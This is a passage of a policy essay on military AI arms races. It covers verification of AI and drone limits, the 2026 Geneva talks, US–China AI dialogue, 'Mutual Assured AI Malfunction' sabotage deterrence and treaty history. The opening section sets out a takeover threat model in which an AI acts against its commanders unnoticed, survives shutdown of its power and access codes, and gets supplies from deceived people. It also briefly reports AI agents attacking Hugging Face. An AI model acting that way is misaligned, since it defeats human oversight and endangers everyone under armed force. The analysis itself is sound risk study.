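Science fiction usually prefers a machine that takes over the army. To keep control of armed force against everyone who wanted it back, an AI system would need all of these things to go its way:

1. Armed forces connect a great many weapons to the system, or to copies of it.
2. The system acts against its commanders, and they do not notice until it controls a large force.
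3. It survives their attempts to cut its power, its communications and its access codes.
4. It keeps its weapons fuelled, loaded and repaired.
5. No other force, at home or abroad, can defeat it.

For now the fourth step is probably the hardest. A small drone may fly for half an hour before it needs a new battery, and many attack drones can strike only once. A fighter jet needs mechanics, fuel and spare parts from hundreds of companies. People do nearly all of this work and could stop doing it. Soldiers could also turn off the electricity at a data centre, provided they knew which one to go to and no copy of the AI was running elsewhere.

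Software without weapons needs far less support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face using computers that other people kept running. An AI system might also get supplies from people who thought its orders came from their commanders, or from a general who hoped to use it for a coup.

The supply barrier may weaken for ordinary military reasons. Armies want driverless supply lorries because drivers get killed, and manufacturers want robots because they are cheaper than workers. Each purchase could be sensible and still remove some of the people whose refusal to supply a machine would stop it. A race would encourage governments to make these purchases sooner and to connect more weapons to the same software.

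Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about superintelligence, which could presumably read a list like the one above and plan for every step. That would make the barriers much less reassuring. No experiment has come close to testing all five steps, so the argument rests on reasoning about what a far more capable machine could do. That reasoning may be correct, but it gives no basis for a precise probability.

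Governments could also lose control of their automated forces without a rebellion. Suppose that two rivals depend on these forces so heavily that either would lose a war if it switched them off for an hour. Officers could still switch them off, but neither government would dare to go first. If this standoff lasted, both governments would in practice have lost control, even if both systems did exactly what their makers intended. To regain it, both sides would have to stand down together, which would require them to talk and to check that the other had done it.

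### Small risks over many years

A disaster can be unlikely in any one year and still quite likely over a lifetime. If the yearly chance is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% a year, that comes to about 26% over 30 years.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 55% |
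| 2% | 18% | 45% | 80% |

Modest improvements are therefore worth having. Halving a 1% yearly risk would lower the 30-year risk from 26% to 14%. But the formula assumes the same risk every year, and a race might concentrate most of the danger in a few years when armies have fielded new systems but do not yet understand them.

Nobody has measured the yearly rate for any of these routes. The world has had at least two nuclear powers since 1949, and no two of them have fought a nuclear war in those 77 years. A constant yearly risk of 3.8% would still produce such a run one time in 20, so the record is compatible with a risk of 3% a year or one in a million. For wars that begin with a failure of military AI, there are only a few years of experience and no cases, so any yearly figure is a judgment.

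## Whether rivals can limit the race

Two governments can both want to reduce the yearly risk of disaster even if they disagree about how high it is, but they must agree on what each will give up. A workable limit needs a definition of what it covers, a way for each side to check on the other, and a reason for both to comply.

The first obstacle to a limit is defining the weapons it covers. In 2018 China told other governments that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined such a weapon as one that nobody could stop once it had started, and that could teach itself abilities its makers never expected. No sensible military would want that weapon, so China would lose nothing by banning it. The Pentagon's definition, by contrast, covers the automatic guns that protect ships, which no navy will give up. A useful limit has to fall between these two definitions,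 and wherever it falls, somebody will design a weapon just outside it.

The reason not to cheat is partly a matter of time. Suppose that two careful states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year, and one secretly starts to go fast. If the other side finds out after k years and then goes fast for good, the cheat gains 1 a year until then (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 a year for ever after (2 instead of 3). If it values each year at a fraction d of the year before, it does better to stay honest when

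dᵏ ≥ ½

An agreement can survive if cheating would be discovered within about six and a half years when d is 0.9, or just under two years when d is 0.7. (Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress follows a similar logic.) But this calculation assumes that the cheating side can still be punished once it is discovered. If a year of secret work could give one side a permanent lead, the threat of a later race would not deter it from cheating.

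### Why code is harder to check than missiles

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads. Each side watched the other's silos by satellite and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Small mistakes in the count didn't matter much, because a country that hid ten missiles would still have faced retaliation from hundreds. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the treaty expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor.

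One hidden copy of banned software is enough to defeat a limit, since its owner can load it onto 100,000 drones in a night. A technician can also change a drone's settings after the inspectors have gone home. Inspection is also more dangerous for the side that allows it than it is with missiles, because someone who reads a drone's targeting code may learn how to fool the drone. Counting missiles reveals little about how to shoot them down.

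Large computing sites are the most promising thing to check. Training the biggest AI models takes buildings full of specialised chips, with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see, and few companies can make the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips are doing:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anybody altered the model, but it doesn't reveal the model.
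2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask which run they came from.
4. The developer proves its answer by repeating a small part of that run.

If a government used 1% of its chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. They would miss any chips the government had never declared, so somebody would also have to track chip sales. Such inspections could help enforce an agreement on superintelligence, but they would do almost nothing to limit swarms of attack drones, whose much smaller programs can be trained on a few ordinary computers.

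Inspectors could watch a drone swarm obey an order to return, but that would show only what its software did that day. A government could also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the software and later let them check it against the fingerprints of drones they chose at random. This would keep the code secret, but the inspectors would have to trust each drone's own computer to report the right fingerprint. An army that updated its drones every week would also have to report a new fingerprint every week.

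Rivals can check limits on warships, bombers and drones the size of fighter jets by counting them. Counting small drones is hopeless, because Ukraine alone deploys thousands a day and a hobbyist's quadcopter can carry a grenade. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many of them need a person's approval to attack.

Armies can at least record human approval of attacks. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and make the record's digital fingerprint available to an international body. After a suspicious attack, investigators could request the record and use the fingerprint to detect any later changes. This can only catch violations afterwards, and a record that an operator approved an attack doesn't show that he thought about it. Visiting inspectors could also count the operators.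 If ten people supervise 1,000 drones in a fast battle, inspectors would have reason to doubt that they check every target, even without reading the drones' code.

### Two more years in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments add separate protocols for particular weapons. The talks have gone on for more than a decade. Before a review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that governments begin negotiating binding rules.

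About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Any of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked it, because they decide by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president as telling reporters that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties agreed instead, early on 21 November, to "elaborate" an instrument over two years.

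Government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should be binding. They had already agreed on elements of a possible text, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions seem fair, but states that blocked binding rules in 2026 will be able to do so again in 2028.

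The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to a vote the month before, in which 163 states, most of the world, backed a call to negotiate an instrument in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Anews. But a committee vote needs only a majority and creates no obligations, so a government can support the call without changing any of its weapons.

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are hard to predict, that nobody may be accountable for what they do, and that criminals and armed groups will get them too. The Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Opponents think the existing laws of war are enough. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that when the same forum failed to agree in 2021, the American delegation said it preferred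 a non-binding text clarifying what the law already requires, while Russia did not want to commit itself in advance.

The American argument is stronger than campaigners tend to admit, because the law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine picks the target. But that law mostly applies to one attack at a time. Two swarms could start a flash war by sinking only warships, which are lawful targets once fighting has begun. A ban on weapons that target people wouldn't prevent such a war either. To prevent one, the drafters would have to restrict how automated systems respond to each other's attacks, but the public debate in Geneva has mostly been about other things.

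The forum has succeeded before. In 1995 it banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But armies had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier, so they gave up very little.

Countries that want a treaty could also write one without the others, perhaps through the General Assembly. In 1997, countries agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines without America, Russia or China, and most countries joined. The ban probably saved many lives. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they wanted mines on their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would come under the same pressure, and it wouldn't bind the countries whose race matters most.

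### Washington and Beijing

In theory, two countries can reach a deal more easily than 128. China and the United States held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, and sent delegations to Switzerland the next year. People who were there told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit something as a trap. They had some reason for suspicion, since the United States was restricting their supply of chips at the time.

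In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be much broader. The agreed wording would still allow software to read satellite data, rate how credible a warning was and tell the president how long he had to respond. The statement also didn't provide for inspections. Neither side wanted a machine to launch its missiles, so the statement required little of either side, which is probably why they could agree on it.

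Talks resumed in 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September without signing a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue; the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

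An incident line needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify using the line. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

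Such a line could prevent a war if it let one government say "that was an accident" before the other retaliated. But a government can only report what it knows, and OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The other government also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. China had also suspended military contacts in 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and the two armed forces made little use of them even after restoring them, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. American and Chinese officers held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

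The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. A few days earlier, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents, not a working session of experts.

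Bessent went further after returning home, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a quotation that did not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

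Even Bessent's version leaves large gaps. A general who switches on a swarm and then leaves it unsupervised would still count as a human being involved. A flash war could also begin with a series of small automatic replies, none of which would count as a "major military operation" until it was too late. Still, Bessent's version goes beyond the 2024 statement in one important way, by covering conventional weapons.

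The rest of the summit offered little encouragement for firm limits. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration the same day, but *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists four subjects in the declaration, and AI is not one of them. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that China threatened countermeasures, although China's account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI.

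Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told VOA that the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations between the United States and China allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. That fits the finding that openness is least likely to calm a race when it shows that the gap between rivals is small.

### Deterrence by sabotage

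If governments can't agree on limits, they might still impose them on each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is supposed to work like this:

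1. A state begins a project that might produce superintelligence.
2. Its rival finds out, through spies, satellites or purchases of chips.
3. The rival fears that the project will give the first state permanent dominance, or that everybody will lose control of the result. Waiting looks worse than acting.
4. It sabotages the project. It would probably start with secret cyberattacks that spoil the training, then attack power and cooling, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort.
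5. The first state can foresee all this, so it doesn't begin, or it lets its rival see enough to be sure that the project is harmless.

The three authors think great powers are already more or less in this position. Their view has some merit, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. Sabotage also doesn't always start a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly made, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran did not go to war over it.

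But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and China and America do. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, and r the chance that sabotage would start a war. If L is the harm of being dominated and W the harm of the war, a government has reason to attack when

s × q × L > r × W

Suppose it thinks domination would be as bad as the war, so that L equals W, and puts s at 40% and q at 50%. It should then attack if the risk of war is below 20%. It might therefore knowingly take a 15% chance of a great-power war to slow down a computer project that has only a 50% chance of being dangerous.

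The comparison with the Cold War fails here because a state that holds back under MAIM may act too late, whereas under nuclear deterrence, as Tan points out, it can expect to survive. A state under MAIM therefore has to act on a guess about someone else's research, and the guess will often be wrong. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is dangerous, and that spies flag 90% of the dangerous projects but also 10% of the harmless ones. Then only about a third of the flagged projects are dangerous, and a government that sabotaged all of them would mostly be attacking harmless research.

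The target can also adapt. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme. A government that expected attacks on its data centres might bury the centres or spread them out, which would give its rival a reason to strike before the work was finished.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang know that their proposal, MAIM, could escalate. They want governments to state in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would respond, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible, but inspections would help more, because they would let a government show that its project was harmless. But two governments that could agree on red lines and inspections would already have most of an arms-control treaty, and wouldn't need to threaten each other's power stations. MAIM also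 can't limit drone software, which doesn't need a giant data centre that a rival could attack.

### The law on enhanced soldiers

No treaty deals specifically with human enhancement, so lawyers have to work with rules that governments wrote for other purposes.

The first is Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. An implant that aims a gun might well count as a means of warfare, but a pill that keeps a soldier awake probably doesn't, and the soldier is a person, not a weapon. Each state reviews its own equipment and doesn't have to publish the result. China and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States isn't, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

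Medical ethics protects soldiers more directly. In 1947, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors wrote that the subject's voluntary consent was absolutely essential to an experiment. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids experiments without free consent. The United States and Russia have ratified it, but China has only signed it. Governments also make exceptions. In the Gulf War of 1991, American regulators let the Pentagon give troops the drug pyridostigmine bromide as an unproven protection against nerve gas, without asking for their informed consent. Congress later allowed only the president to waive the consent requirement in such cases.

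The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents that have no protective or other peaceful purpose. An army that edited its soldiers' genes with a modified virus would presumably argue that it was protecting them, say from radiation, and not using the virus against anyone. It might well win that argument. The convention would clearly apply only if the virus were meant to harm the enemy.

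None of these rules was written with brain implants in mind, which leaves a gap in how they apply to prisoners. Captors may take a prisoner's military equipment, but they may not operate on him without a medical reason. It is unclear what they should do if the equipment is inside his skull and may still be sending signals.

A dedicated treaty would also be hard to verify. Doctors could find an implant with a scan, but governments would have to let foreigners examine their soldiers, and few would agree to that. A drug might leave no trace after a few days.

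### A treaty that worked and one that did not

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had got rid of 2,692. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the inspectors could X-ray the containers as they left. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single missile was enough to prove a violation.

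The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing and fielding a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Even so, 30 years without those missiles in Europe was a considerable achievement.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command at Biopreparat, said after he defected that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although they had ended their offensive programme. Governments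 tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheats and learn commercial secrets.

| Condition | INF missiles | Biological weapons | Largest AI projects | Drone software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Yes, by range | Partly, by purpose | Possible, by computing power | Disputed |
| Rivals can check | Yes | No | Partly | Hardly |
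| A little cheating is harmless | Mostly | No | Probably not | No |
| Both sides want the limit | Yes, by 1987 | The Soviet Union did not | Not yet | Not yet |

Drone software resembles biological weapons in that it is small, easy to hide, and similar to things civilians make for good reasons. The largest AI projects fall somewhere between biological weapons and missiles, and they become more like missiles as chips become easier to track.

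The last condition can change faster than the others. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Their statement came with no more mechanism for carrying it out than the one from Shenzhen. Their talks in Iceland the next year collapsed over American missile defence, but they signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 declaration with helping to make the treaty possible. Gorbachev had decided to get rid of the missiles, and he accepted inspections that his predecessors would have called spying. No leader in Washington or Beijing has offered anything similar for military AI.

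Some limits don't need inspectors, because a country benefits from them even if its rival cheats. Kennedy's locks on American nuclear weapons were one example. Another would be a rule that only a person can order a counter-attack. If China adopted it, China would be less likely to start a war by accident, whatever the United States did. Either country could adopt the rule without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.
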